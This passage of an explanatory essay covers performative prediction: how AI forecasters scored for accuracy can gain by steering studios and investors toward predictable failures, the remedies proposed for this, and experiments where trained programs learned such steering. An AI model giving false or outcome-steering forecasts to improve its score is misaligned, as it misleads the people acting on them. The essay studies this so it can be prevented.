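Each studio does better with the software, whatever its competitor does. If the competitor uses readers, switching raises a studio's chance from 44% to 50.5%. If the competitor already uses the software, switching raises it from 40.5% to 42.5%. But once both have switched, each has a 42.5% chance, down from 44% when both used readers. The second studio no longer corrects the first one's mistakes, because the same error misleads both.

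Sharing the software beats using separate readers if the software is accurate enough. In this example, it must rank the hit first more than 76% of the time, assuming its errors are split equally between second and last place. Using both methods gives the best outcome in the table because readers and software make different mistakes. A single studio could get some of this benefit by reserving part of its budget for scripts that its readers love but the software ranks low.

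Real studios probably depend on shared forecasts less than those in the example. Sony, STX and Warner's international division all used Cinelytic, but each customer enters its own cast and release plans, and executives can overrule the result. Software that assesses scripts directly allows fewer such differences. In TheWrap's test, Quilty suggested the director Brett Ratner, in its lower budget range, for a boxing drama, a comedy about a doll and a period vampire film. If many producers followed the same suggestions, their films could become more alike even if every script was original.

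Shared software would also make mistakes harder to notice. Brian Tart's misjudgement of Marie Kondo's book became apparent only because another publisher disagreed with him. If every publisher had relied on the same low forecast, nobody would have discovered the error.

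## What an AI forecaster rewarded for accuracy has reason to do

When every studio acts on the same low forecast for a film, nobody finds out whether it was wrong. A forecaster whose pay depends on accuracy could benefit from this, because a film without promotion is usually easy to predict. Software has the same incentive if its training rewards accurate forecasts and those forecasts affect the outcome. An incentive here means only that some behaviour would improve the score, and the software need not want anything. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that an incentive can exist without a program learning to follow it.

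### Where proper scoring rules fail

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which honest reporting gives the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Let S(p, q) be the expected score for reporting a probability p when the true chance is q. The rule is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q)

for every p and q, and strictly proper if every dishonest report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper once we put a minus sign in front of it, so that higher scores are better. So is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, large language models learn to predict text using the same measure.

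Suppose a film has a 30% chance of success whatever anyone predicts. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 10% has an expected squared error of 0.25, so lying worsens the expected score. But honest forecasts also score better when the outcome is more predictable, so a forecaster that can influence the film's chance of success can improve its score by making either success or failure more certain.

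The forecaster has this power when the studio markets a film fully only if the forecast is at least 0.5. A forecast of either 0.6 or 0.2 would prove accurate if issued, but the expected squared error is 0.24 for the first and 0.16 for the second. The logarithmic score also favours the lower forecast, with an expected score of −0.50 compared with −0.67. A forecaster rewarded under either rule therefore does better by predicting failure, although this costs the studio an average of $10 million per film.

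The incentive favours predictable outcomes, whether successes or failures. If full marketing gave the film a 90% chance of success, the higher forecast would have an error of only 0.09, and the forecaster would score better by predicting success. But full marketing would have to raise the chance above 80% to make the film easier to predict than one with a 20% chance, and few films or books have such good prospects. In a market where most titles fail, rewarding accuracy will usually favour forecasts of failure.

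### How far from honest the best forecast can be

Both forecasts in that example are correct, but when outcomes respond gradually to the forecast, the forecast with the best score is usually false. For the film whose chance of success is 0.1 + 0.6p when the forecast is p, the correct forecast is 0.25. If the forecaster says 0.24 instead, the chance falls to 0.244. The inaccuracy adds 0.000016 to the expected squared error, but the outcome is also more predictable, which reduces the error by about 0.003. For small lies, the penalty grows with the square of the lie's size while the benefit grows in proportion to it, so a slightly dishonest forecast nearly always scores better than the correct one.

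*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* proves that, under any smooth, strictly proper rule, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never has the best score if people's reaction to forecasts is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. Under squared error, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting chance can be as much as half the strength of the feedback. For example, if a forecast of p gives a film a chance of 0.2 + 0.4p, the honest forecast is 33%, because it produces a 33% chance. The best-scoring forecast is 0%, which produces a 20% chance.

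In one of the paper's examples, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, much like the one in Merton's story, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Readers are assumed to react in such a way that a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct if published. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so an AI rewarded for accuracy has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which would probably let the bank survive. The AI can get a lower error with a false forecast. If it says that a run is certain, the chance of one becomes 94.6% and the expected error is 0.054, the lowest possible in this example.

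The paper also reports a simulation with five possible outcomes and 1,000 randomly generated reactions, for which 948 runs finished within the time limit. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, about the same as wrongly moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance exceeded 0.138. These figures show that large errors do not require an unusual reaction, but the figures are not estimates for any real market because the simulated reactions were random and linear.

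For events with two outcomes, a different scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to honest as its designer likes, provided there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But such a rule must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and software trained on the rule might learn little about chances near 1/2. With three outcomes, such as a flop, a modest success and a hit, no proper scoring rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honest ones. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with audits, but that model also covers only two outcomes.

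A rule that guarantees nearly honest forecasts can still favour one such forecast over another. If a designer made the reward increase with the probability of success, a forecaster for the film with two correct forecasts would get a higher reward for forecasting 0.6. That would suit the studio, but only because someone had chosen in advance to favour success.

### Forecasts for each possible decision

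The studio could instead ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of success under each possible decision. An honest forecaster would answer 0.6 with full marketing and 0.2 without it. If the forecast influences the film only through this decision, there is no feedback, because both numbers remain correct whatever the studio does.

That condition is hard to meet. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the example of a professor who receives a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecast that the professor will dislike the meal may lead the professor to order a cheaper dish, which makes the forecast come true. Similarly, choosing "full marketing" doesn't determine how hard the publicity staff will work on a film they expect to fail. Boeken and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, correct conditional forecasts are guaranteed to exist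 only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision.

Even then, the studio can only score the forecast for the option it chooses. Suppose the forecaster truthfully reports a 0.2 chance of success without full marketing but falsely reports a 0.1 chance with it. The studio decides against full marketing, so the false forecast is never tested. The film succeeds 20% of the time, and the forecaster's expected error is 0.16. An honest forecaster would have led the studio to market the film fully and would have had an expected error of 0.24.

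A less obvious lie would work too. A success is worth $50 million and full marketing costs $10 million more than little marketing, so the studio will choose little marketing unless full marketing raises the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points. The forecaster could report a 0.35 chance of success with full marketing, which would look like an ordinary judgement that the campaign would help a little but not enough. The studio would see from its records only that the forecaster was right about films with little marketing.

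Changing the scoring rule does not solve this. As Hudson explains, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric rule can guarantee the best choice when one forecaster advises a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designer doesn't have to decide which ones are desirable.

Boeken and colleagues proved a broader result that covers decision-makers who may respond to forecasts in any way. Under ordinary scoring rules, a forecaster may then score best by giving a false forecast even for the chosen option. Suppose a film has a 50% chance of success with one campaign and a 5% chance with another, and the studio chooses the second only if the forecast for it is exactly 10%. An honest forecaster has an expected error of 0.25, while one who falsely says 10% has an expected error of only 0.05. A studio that behaved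 like this would be very odd. The earlier result matters more in practice because a sensible studio would choose the option with the best forecast.

### Random decisions and a share of the profits

Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision-maker sometimes choose at random, so that every option has some chance of being tested. Boeken and colleagues describe the scoring method, which divides each score by the probability that the studio would make the decision it made. Suppose the studio takes the option that looks worse 5% of the time. An error on that option is then multiplied by 20, which exactly offsets how rarely the studio takes it. The expected total is therefore the sum of the expected errors for both options, whichever one the forecaster makes look better. This total is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 for an honest forecaster and 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 for one who reports 0.1 for full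 marketing, so the forecaster no longer improves its expected score by lying.

The studio must actually choose the worse option for some films. If full marketing is better for all of them, one film in 20 gets too little marketing, at an average cost of $10 million. That may be acceptable for marketing, but scoring forecasts for rejected scripts this way would require the studio to make some of the films. Hudson adds that people may not keep a promise to take a very bad option at random, and may not know the exact probabilities of their own decisions. Lowering the probability of the worse option makes the method cheaper, but the studio then needs a very large number of cases before the scores are informative.

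Boeken and colleagues suggest another score, which removes the reward for predictability by leaving out the part of the squared error that comes from chance. If n similar films receive a forecast f and a share p̂ of them succeed, the inaccuracy alone can be estimated by

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

This averages zero for an honest forecast, whether the film's chance is 0.6 or 0.2, so the forecaster gains nothing by predicting failure. Lying about the option that the studio rejects brings neither a gain nor a penalty. The main difficulty is finding similar cases. A streaming service could group thousands of songs, but a studio with 20 films a year would have to treat very different films as if they were alike.

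The decision-maker could also reward the forecaster for good results, for example with 1% of the film's profits. The forecaster would then have a reason to recommend full marketing, but no reason to give accurate numbers, because forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to the same decision as 0.6 and 0.2. Boeken and colleagues show that a small bonus for accuracy can fix this, as long as it is worth less to the forecaster than the difference between its reward under the best option and under the next best. In the film example that difference is $100,000, or 1% of $10 million, but when two options are nearly equal, the bonus must be tiny.

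This works best when the decision-maker can state exactly what counts as success. A studio can measure profit, but it may also care about its reputation or about making good films, and Hudson notes that specifying everything one wants is often hard. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a report on the safety of AI systems that only make predictions, also objects that rewarding a system for producing the outcomes we want amounts to building an agent that pursues them. People hoped to avoid building such an agent by using a predictor.

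### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", a forecaster scored only on forecasts that nobody reads. A random device decides which forecasts stay sealed, and these are scored once the outcomes are known. A sealed forecast cannot affect a film's marketing, so the forecaster gains nothing by trying to influence the outcome. The drawbacks are that the studio must make some decisions without a forecast, and that only those cases can be used for training.

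Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such forecasts estimate what would happen if nobody read them, a condition that anyone reading one knows is false. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants. For the film that the studio reshoots only after a low forecast, the sealed forecast is 0.2. Once the studio reads this and reshoots the ending, the chance rises to 0.6. The forecast was very useful to the studio as a warning, but it would badly mislead an outside investor who wanted to know how the film would actually do.

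*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises a problem for more capable systems. Even if nobody reads a model's forecast, other models may predict what it would have been, and people may read those predictions. The unread forecast could then still be connected to the outcome. This seems unlikely for a single film, but less so in a market where many investors use similar models.

Heitzig would rather let people read the forecast but remove the forecaster's choice between several correct answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and investors will see the answer. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both prove correct, so a forecaster who picks one is choosing the company's chance of success. Heitzig proposes reporting a range of probabilities set by a fixed rule instead. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the chance without any forecast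 to the value where the forecast would settle if it were repeatedly adjusted for people's reactions. If the film with a chance of 0.1 + 0.6p had a 40% chance without a forecast, the range would be 25% to 40%. The forecaster could no longer pick the answer that suits it, but it would still need an incentive to report the range honestly, and Heitzig acknowledges that proper scoring rules for ranges are hard to design.

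### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson's solution is to have at least two forecasters make conditional forecasts and to score each by how much more accurate it is than its competitors. With two forecasters and squared error, each forecaster's score is the other's error minus its own, so the two scores add up to zero. Steering the studio towards a predictable outcome reduces both errors equally, so neither score changes.

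Suppose one forecaster falsely reports 0.1 for full marketing and the other honestly reports 0.6, while both report 0.2 without it. In Hudson's simplest version, the studio believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so it markets the film fully. The liar's expected error is 0.49 and the honest forecaster's is 0.24, so the liar scores −0.25 and the honest forecaster scores 0.25. If both had reported 0.1, the studio would not have marketed the film fully, and both would have scored zero. But either could then have gained 0.25 by reporting 0.6 instead, so the shared lie is unlikely to last.

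Exaggeration fails for a similar reason. If one forecaster makes a poor option look attractive and the studio takes it, the other can win by forecasting that option honestly. Hudson proved that when neither forecaster can gain by changing its forecasts, the studio takes the best option and both forecasts for that option are honest. He also proved that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so an ordinary accuracy contest is unlikely to do so. Even with zero-sum scoring, forecasts for the other options may still be somewhat inaccurate, though the studio can improve them by choosing at random among options it finds acceptable.

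The main weakness is the assumption that the forecasters have the same information and know the true chances. Real forecasters have different information. Two models trained on the same data may also make the same mistakes, and if both underestimate what marketing can do, neither gains by correcting the other.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training let the networks improve their scores by influencing the decision. Without competition, they became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took but less accurate overall, and the decisions were worse than with competition. Networks trained on the zero-sum score did not develop this behaviour. In a second experiment, competition between two slightly different versions of a network removed steering that it had already learned, and did so faster than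 training that gave it no opportunity to steer. This is good evidence that the scoring works in a simple case, but it does not show how often steering would arise in training that was not designed to produce it.

### Would a trained model learn to steer?

What the forecaster learns to do depends on how training uses the outcomes. Suppose a program forecasts 0.6 for 100 films, the studio markets them fully, and 60 succeed. Ordinary supervised training moves each forecast towards the recorded outcome, so on average the forecast stays at 0.6. In reinforcement learning, the program tries different forecasts, and training makes those that score well more common. If it sometimes forecasts 0.2, the studio markets those films less, only 20% of them succeed, and the average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.16. The program then shifts towards 0.2, even if nobody intended it to discourage marketing.

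This can happen only if the forecasts in training influence the outcomes. A company can safely use reinforcement learning on last year's films, because no forecast can change what those films earned. The risk begins when the company trains the program on the results of forecasts that guided its own spending.

Training on fixed data still leaves some doubt about how a capable model will behave later. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that such data contain no cases in which the model's forecasts influenced the outcome, so training doesn't reward steering. Training also doesn't teach the model to ignore its influence, because the data contain no cases in which a forecast would be expected to influence the outcome but didn't. The data do include many examples of people thinking about the effects of their own predictions, so a model might begin to do the same when people start acting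 on its forecasts.

In the report's example, people use a model to decide whether to buy or sell a share. The model predicts a fall, they sell, and the price falls. They may be unable to prevent this even if they dislike the result, because anyone who expects the price to fall is better off selling. Similarly, a cinema chain that hears a film will flop may sensibly drop it, even though the film might have succeeded if all the chains had shown it.

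In one of the earliest experiments on the question, Krueger and colleagues had a program repeatedly predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But if the program predicted more than 0.5 for one number, the other became less variable at the next step and so easier to predict. Programs with ordinary gradient training, which adjusts a model a little at a time to reduce its current error, did not learn to exploit this.

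The results changed when the researchers kept the same measure of accuracy but added population-based training. This method trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Programs trained this way often learned to give the false forecast, especially in large populations, because a copy that had made its later task easier scored better when the copies were compared.

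This kind of selection could happen in a film market without any special training method. If one company's program had settled on 0.6 and another's on 0.2, a buyer comparing their records would find that the second had the lower error and might reasonably choose it. If other buyers did the same, the market would come to favour the program that discouraged marketing, though neither program had learned to steer. Hudson lists economic competition among the ways steering could arise without anyone intending it.

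Krueger and colleagues also found failures without selection. In another test, a program was meant to maximize only its immediate reward, but it could get more reward later by accepting less now. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, failed this test in three of five runs. Because the program tended to repeat its actions, its estimate of the current action's value wrongly included the benefit of the previous one.

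The researchers then simulated a news service that predicted what users would click on. Population-based training improved the predictions' accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and drove more of them away. Moving programs between copies of the environment, so that they could not benefit from their own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in this simulation. The experiments show that the choice of training method can produce steering, but all of these programs were tiny compared with current language models, so the results do not show how likely a current model is to do it.

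### Stable forecasts and the choice that remains

Much of the theory of repeated forecasting suggests that ordinary learning will not lead a forecaster to influence outcomes to make its forecasts more accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* shows that several common methods, including retraining, repeated gradient training and prediction markets in which no trader has much influence, lead to correct or nearly correct forecasts under suitable conditions. These methods fit the forecast to the latest outcomes without comparing the outcomes that other forecasts would have caused. So when several forecasts would be correct, how predictable each would make the outcome does not affect which one the program reaches.

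The calibrated forecasts that Perdomo studied support this reply. They are performatively stable even in his extreme example, where their error was 25 times the lowest possible. A method that exploited its influence to improve its score would not have kept those forecasts. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, finding the performatively optimal forecast usually requires exploration. Ordinary retraining does not explore in this way, though reinforcement learning and selection among many programs can.

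There is some evidence that the theory extends to language models. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) studied retraining in these models, and its results are similar to the earlier ones on stability. However, a stable forecast can still lead to a bad outcome. If retraining happens to settle on 0.2 for the film, the studio will lose as much money as if the program had steered the forecast there.

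*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter separation between a system's training and the results of its forecasts. The system would learn from a fixed set of data, and the results of its forecasts would never influence the current round of training. Developers also could not use those results to choose between versions of the model, which would rule out the kind of selection that caused failures in the experiments of Krueger and colleagues. Later rounds of training could include the results as ordinary observations. The system could still predict how people would react to its forecasts, but its training would not reward it for causing one reaction rather than another.

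The proposal is theoretical, and its safety guarantee depends on assumptions about training that nobody has tested on a full system. It would remove the reward for steering, but a forecast of 0.2 could still discourage marketing, and the resulting failures would enter the next set of data. Bengio and colleagues therefore leave the choice between several correct forecasts to a separate part of the system, which would follow explicit rules that people could inspect. For the film, someone would have to write a rule for choosing 0.6 over 0.2. Heitzig's fixed range is meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

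Researchers could test a language model for steering with questions that have two correct answers. In half of the questions, the answers might be 0.1 and 0.6, and in the other half 0.4 and 0.9. An honest model could give either answer, but one that steered for accuracy would tend to choose 0.1 and 0.9, which have the lower expected error. A model might also choose them because it was overconfident. To check for overconfidence, the researchers could ask similar questions about events that no forecast could affect and see whether the model's answers were still too extreme.

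## AI forecasts and the investments they guide

A biased forecaster does harm only if somebody acts on its predictions, and investors have little reason to follow software that forecasts worse than they do. In mid-2025 the best human forecasters were still well ahead of AI. By late 2026 the best AI systems had roughly caught up, at least on short-term questions with clear answers. It is less certain how much money people invest on their advice.

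### How good the forecasts are

The best-known comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's president, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gave the name "superforecasters" to people with exceptionally good records. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that answering 50% to every question scores 50, while always being certain and right scores 100. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, as would a person who gave a 68.9% chance to events that all happened and 31.1% to events that never did. The best AI forecasters had reached 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

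However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the statistical adjustment for this difference grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that matching a fixed human score is not the same as competing against people who are forecasting now. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making it because it sells human forecasts.

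The forecasting website Metaculus runs live contests in which ten professionals and the ten best bots answer the same questions over the same period, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means that the humans did better. The bot team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every bot that summer, down from nine in spring.

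An AI that matches superforecasters does not guarantee an investor a profit, because traders make money only when they know something the price does not already reflect. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 entrants did worse than that price and that none reliably beat it. The test for "reliably" was strict because it accounted for there being 527 entrants, so it could have missed a small real advantage. Harford reports that AI systems forecast interest-rate decisions about as well as the market, but no better.

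An investor also needs to know what difference the investment would make. This requires a conditional forecast, and AI systems seem weaker at those. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still placed them below the top superforecasters in November 2026.

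An accurate conditional forecast can still mislead investors. Companies backed by ten funds may usually succeed because funds pick strong companies, in which case the same backing would not save a weak one. Researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test whether AI can distinguish what a decision causes from what is only correlated with it. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which investors cannot do with a start-up.

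### Who acts on them

Hedge funds are the clearest users of AI in investing. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* (2026) describes Citadel teams that have built AI versions of themselves to do research. But Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams, which study individual companies, to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings rather than let it form investment theses on its own. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", in which staff depend too heavily on AI.

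A few smaller funds give AI a larger role. Numerai trades on predictions from a worldwide tournament that AI agents can enter without human help. It manages more than $900 million, up from about $540 million a year earlier, according to Hedgeweek's *Numerai AUM surges towards $1bn as AI hedge fund prepares soft-close* (2026). Knab's *No human in the loop* (2026) reports that AI handles every trade at Standard Signal in New York. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports one founder's claim that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, though founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

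There is therefore still little evidence that AI forecasts decide large investments. All these examples also come from trading, where the buyer of a share usually pays another investor rather than the company. A forecast can still help the company by raising its share price, which makes it cheaper to raise money later. Lenders and venture funds affect a company more directly, because a company they reject may never open, but these examples don't show how either uses AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten expects businesses to consult AI forecasters before they start new product lines, but this prediction isn't evidence that they do so now.

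### How far a forecaster can move the outcome

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a measure of how much a company can change people's behaviour by changing its software. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate it with a traffic service, whose performative power is how much it could alter traffic by publishing different predictions.

For each participant u, let z(u) be the current data about that participant and z_f(u) the data that would result if the company took action f, such as releasing a new forecasting rule. Performative power is

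P = the largest value, over all possible actions f, of (1/n) Σᵤ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

where n is the number of participants, E is the average over chance, and dist measures how far apart the two sets of data are. The definition requires no knowledge of the company's motives or profits.

Suppose many start-ups each seek $10 million from ten funds, and each fund gives a start-up either $1 million or nothing. The participants are the start-ups, and the distance is the change in the money each receives. A forecaster that advises one fund can change a start-up's funding by at most $1 million. A forecaster that advises all ten can change it by up to $10 million, or by about $5 million on average if the funds follow its advice only half the time. A forecaster's power is roughly proportional to the number of funds it advises multiplied by how often they follow its advice.

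Power also limits how much a company can gain by steering outcomes to make its forecasts look accurate, so a forecaster with few followers would gain almost nothing. Hardt and colleagues proved that a company that learns only from existing data has an expected error at most 4LP higher than one that also accounts for its own influence, where P is the company's power and L is the most that the error can change per unit of change in the data.

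Competition usually reduces this power. If each participant picks one of C similar companies at random, each company has 1/C of a monopoly's power, but if the companies collude, they regain all of it. Forecasting companies could produce a similar result without colluding if they use the same underlying model. Astral Codex Ten describes the typical AI forecaster as a research program wrapped around a model such as ChatGPT or Claude. When several forecasters share a model, a change to it can shift all their forecasts together, so some of the power belongs to the model's developer.

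Whether people will trust AI forecasts is harder to predict. Astral Codex Ten argues that an 11% forecast sounds falsely precise from a person but natural from a machine, and that a branded product is easier to cite than a panel of strangers. Yet its author showed distrust himself when he asked two AI forecasters about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement had been putting money and energy into. They estimated the chance at 1% and 2.2%, and he did not give up. If the donors had believed the forecasts and withdrawn, the treaty would have become even less likely.

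### Ten funds and one model

Shared software matters most when a company needs several backers. Suppose a start-up must raise money from at least five of the ten funds to survive. A good start-up succeeds if it gets the money, and a bad one fails either way. Each fund follows its model, which correctly classifies 80% of good start-ups and 80% of bad ones.

| | Ten funds, one shared model | Ten funds, independent models |
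|---|---|---|
| Average number of funds backing a good start-up | 8 | 8 |
| Good start-ups that raise enough money | 80% | 99.4% |
| Bad start-ups that raise enough money | 20% | 3.3% |

When ten investors use independent models to judge a good start-up, it still gets six backers if four of the models are wrong. If all ten investors use one shared model that is just as accurate, a single mistake leaves the start-up with no backers.

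The shared model's mistakes are also harder to detect. Out of 100 good start-ups and 100 bad ones, it rejects 20 good and 80 bad. All 100 rejected companies then fail, the good ones for lack of money, so every rejection looks correct in the records. A fund with an independent model would also reject 20 good start-ups, but about 98% of those would raise enough from the other nine funds and succeed. The fund would soon see that its model was missing good companies.

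Independence is a disadvantage when companies need fewer backers. If one backer were enough, ten independent funds would together finance 89% of the bad start-ups, while funds sharing one model would finance only 20%. Independence helps most when an investment needs broad agreement, as a large funding round often does.

Real AI forecasters fall between these extremes. Astral Codex Ten asked two of them how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040, and they answered 7% and 8.8%. The agreement could reflect similar underlying models, but a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, so it may instead come from the evidence. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Averaging identical forecasts would not have changed the score, so the leading bots must have differed in some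 of their errors. The maker of one bot added Grok, xAI's model, to a group of other models because its answers tended to differ from theirs.

### What happened to option prices

Option trading is a precedent, because prices moved towards a model after traders began using it. A call option is the right to buy shares at a fixed price by a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for pricing such options, and Robert C. Merton, son of the sociologist who named the self-fulfilling prophecy, refined the theory. They showed that, under certain assumptions, a constantly adjusted mix of shares and borrowed money would earn exactly what the option earned, so the two should cost the same. The assumptions included no trading fees and share prices that move in independent steps, with extreme jumps very rare.

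The formula did not fit the market at first. On the Chicago Board Options Exchange's opening day in April 1973, prices were 30% to 40% above the formula's, according to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*. The trader Mathew Gladstein called Scholes and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes checked and persuaded him that the market was wrong, and Gladstein asked his firm for more money to trade with.

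Such trading pushes prices towards the formula. If the model values an option at $5 and buyers are paying $6.75, a trader can sell the option, combine $5 of the proceeds with borrowed money to buy shares that match it, and keep $1.75. As more traders sell, the price falls towards $5. Black also sold sheets of theoretical prices, which some traders quoted directly. In *Constructing a market, performing theory*, MacKenzie and Millo (2003) concluded that the theory succeeded because traders used it in this way and because markets changed to fit its assumptions better, not because it had described an existing pattern.

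Authority alone would not have made the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula come true. Black and Scholes were young economists who had trouble getting their paper published. *MacKenzie's Engine* (Healy, 2006) quotes MacKenzie rejecting the "crude claim" that any arbitrary formula would have come true if important enough people had proposed it. A trader who followed a bad formula would have sold options too cheaply and lost money to anyone who noticed.

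The fit broke down after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6% in a day, which is practically impossible under the model. Some large investors had been protecting themselves with a method based on option theory that required selling as prices fell. When many sold at once, they pushed prices down further, which required more selling. The crash is MacKenzie and Bamford's main example of "counterperformativity", in which using a model undermines its assumptions. They call such causal accounts tentative, and economists still disagree about how much this selling contributed to it. Since the crash, options that protect against a large fall have generally cost more than the formula implies when it uses the same volatility (the expected size of price swings) for every option on a share.

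For AI forecasts, the crash is a more worrying precedent than the formula's rise. Option prices moved towards the formula's predictions because anyone could profit from the difference, and each option's expiry soon settled who was right. A start-up has no expiry date and no matching mix of shares to show what it is worth. But the crash required only that many investors follow similar rules at the same time, which shared AI models would make easier.

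### Forecasts of AI progress

AI companies make the largest investments that depend on forecasts of AI. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, November 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in a securities filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is nearly a thousand times the money that Numerai manages. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion for the quarter, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate, or a little over three years if revenue quadrupled. The plan makes sense only if Anthropic expects to keep growing fast.

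The expectation that AI will progress may help bring that progress about. Investors who expect powerful AI pay for more computing and more researchers, which tend to produce better models, and better models make the next round of funding easier to justify. If everyone had expected progress to stall, developers would have had less to spend and would probably have made less progress.

But present demand could also explain the spending. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had risen about twelvefold in a year, from $1.4 billion, and investors would fund most businesses growing that fast, whatever they believed about the future of AI. The filing cannot show how much of the spending comes from present demand and how much from forecasts.

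Well-known public forecasts of AI progress have probably had little influence on it. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Alexander counts that forecast as a miss because AI did solve one. A single 5% event can happen by chance, but repeated misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to bad luck. If these low forecasts had guided spending, they should have slowed progress, but the people who controlled the budgets evidently expected more.

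Not every forecast of AI has been too low. An earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, extended past trends to project that language models would match superforecasters in late 2026. They did so by July, well within the range it gave. The projection probably didn't cause much of the improvement, so a forecast of AI progress can be correct without being self-fulfilling.

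Investment in AI can help fulfil a forecast of better models while also making a forecast of high profits less likely to come true. Suppose five companies all expect huge demand for AI and predict that more computing will improve their models, so each builds data centres. The models do improve, but customers can now choose among five suppliers with capacity to fill, and competition may push prices too low to repay the investment.

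### What losses and rivals can correct

Money invested because of a mistaken forecast is unavailable to better projects. Losses can expose bad forecasts, often within weeks in trading, but data centres and young companies take years to show a loss. In the meantime, new investment can raise the value of what earlier investors bought, which makes the original forecast look good. A fund's losses also don't show whether it turned down good companies.

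Some forecasts are almost impossible to prove wrong. Nobody can check the answer about colds until 2040, and a donor who withdrew funding because of it would never learn what the money might have achieved. The reply in such cases is that rivals profit from other people's errors. The founder who made $2 million on Kalshi offers some support for this. He said that his AI had already taken most of the easy money and that others with similar systems were now competing for the rest, which suggests that mistaken prices in that market did not last.

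That remedy works less well for start-ups. A rival that spotted the 20 good companies rejected by the shared model could not save them by investing $1 million in each, because each needs five backers. A larger investor with an independent reason to believe in a company could finance it alone and keep the profit. It is even harder to profit when the model overrates a company, because someone who thinks a private company is overvalued usually has no way to bet against it and can only decline to invest.

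Some forecasts of high returns defeat themselves when many investors act on them. Suppose a share costs $100 and an accurate forecaster expects it to reach $120 in a year. If many funds buy at once and drive the price to $115, a later buyer earns about 4% instead of 20%, even if the share does reach $120. Forecasts of failure do not defeat themselves in this way, because each fund that stays away makes it harder for the company to survive.

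Harford is uneasy that some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems behind AI forecasts, since people often make predictions in order to shape the future. Hardt and colleagues offer some reassurance with a model in which two competing companies with interchangeable services have no performative power, because participants can always choose the less demanding one. A start-up has that protection only if it can find investors who use a different forecaster. Otherwise, it may rewrite its plans to get a better forecast, as MacKenzie and Bamford say financial firms gamed the models used to regulate them before the crisis of 2007–08.

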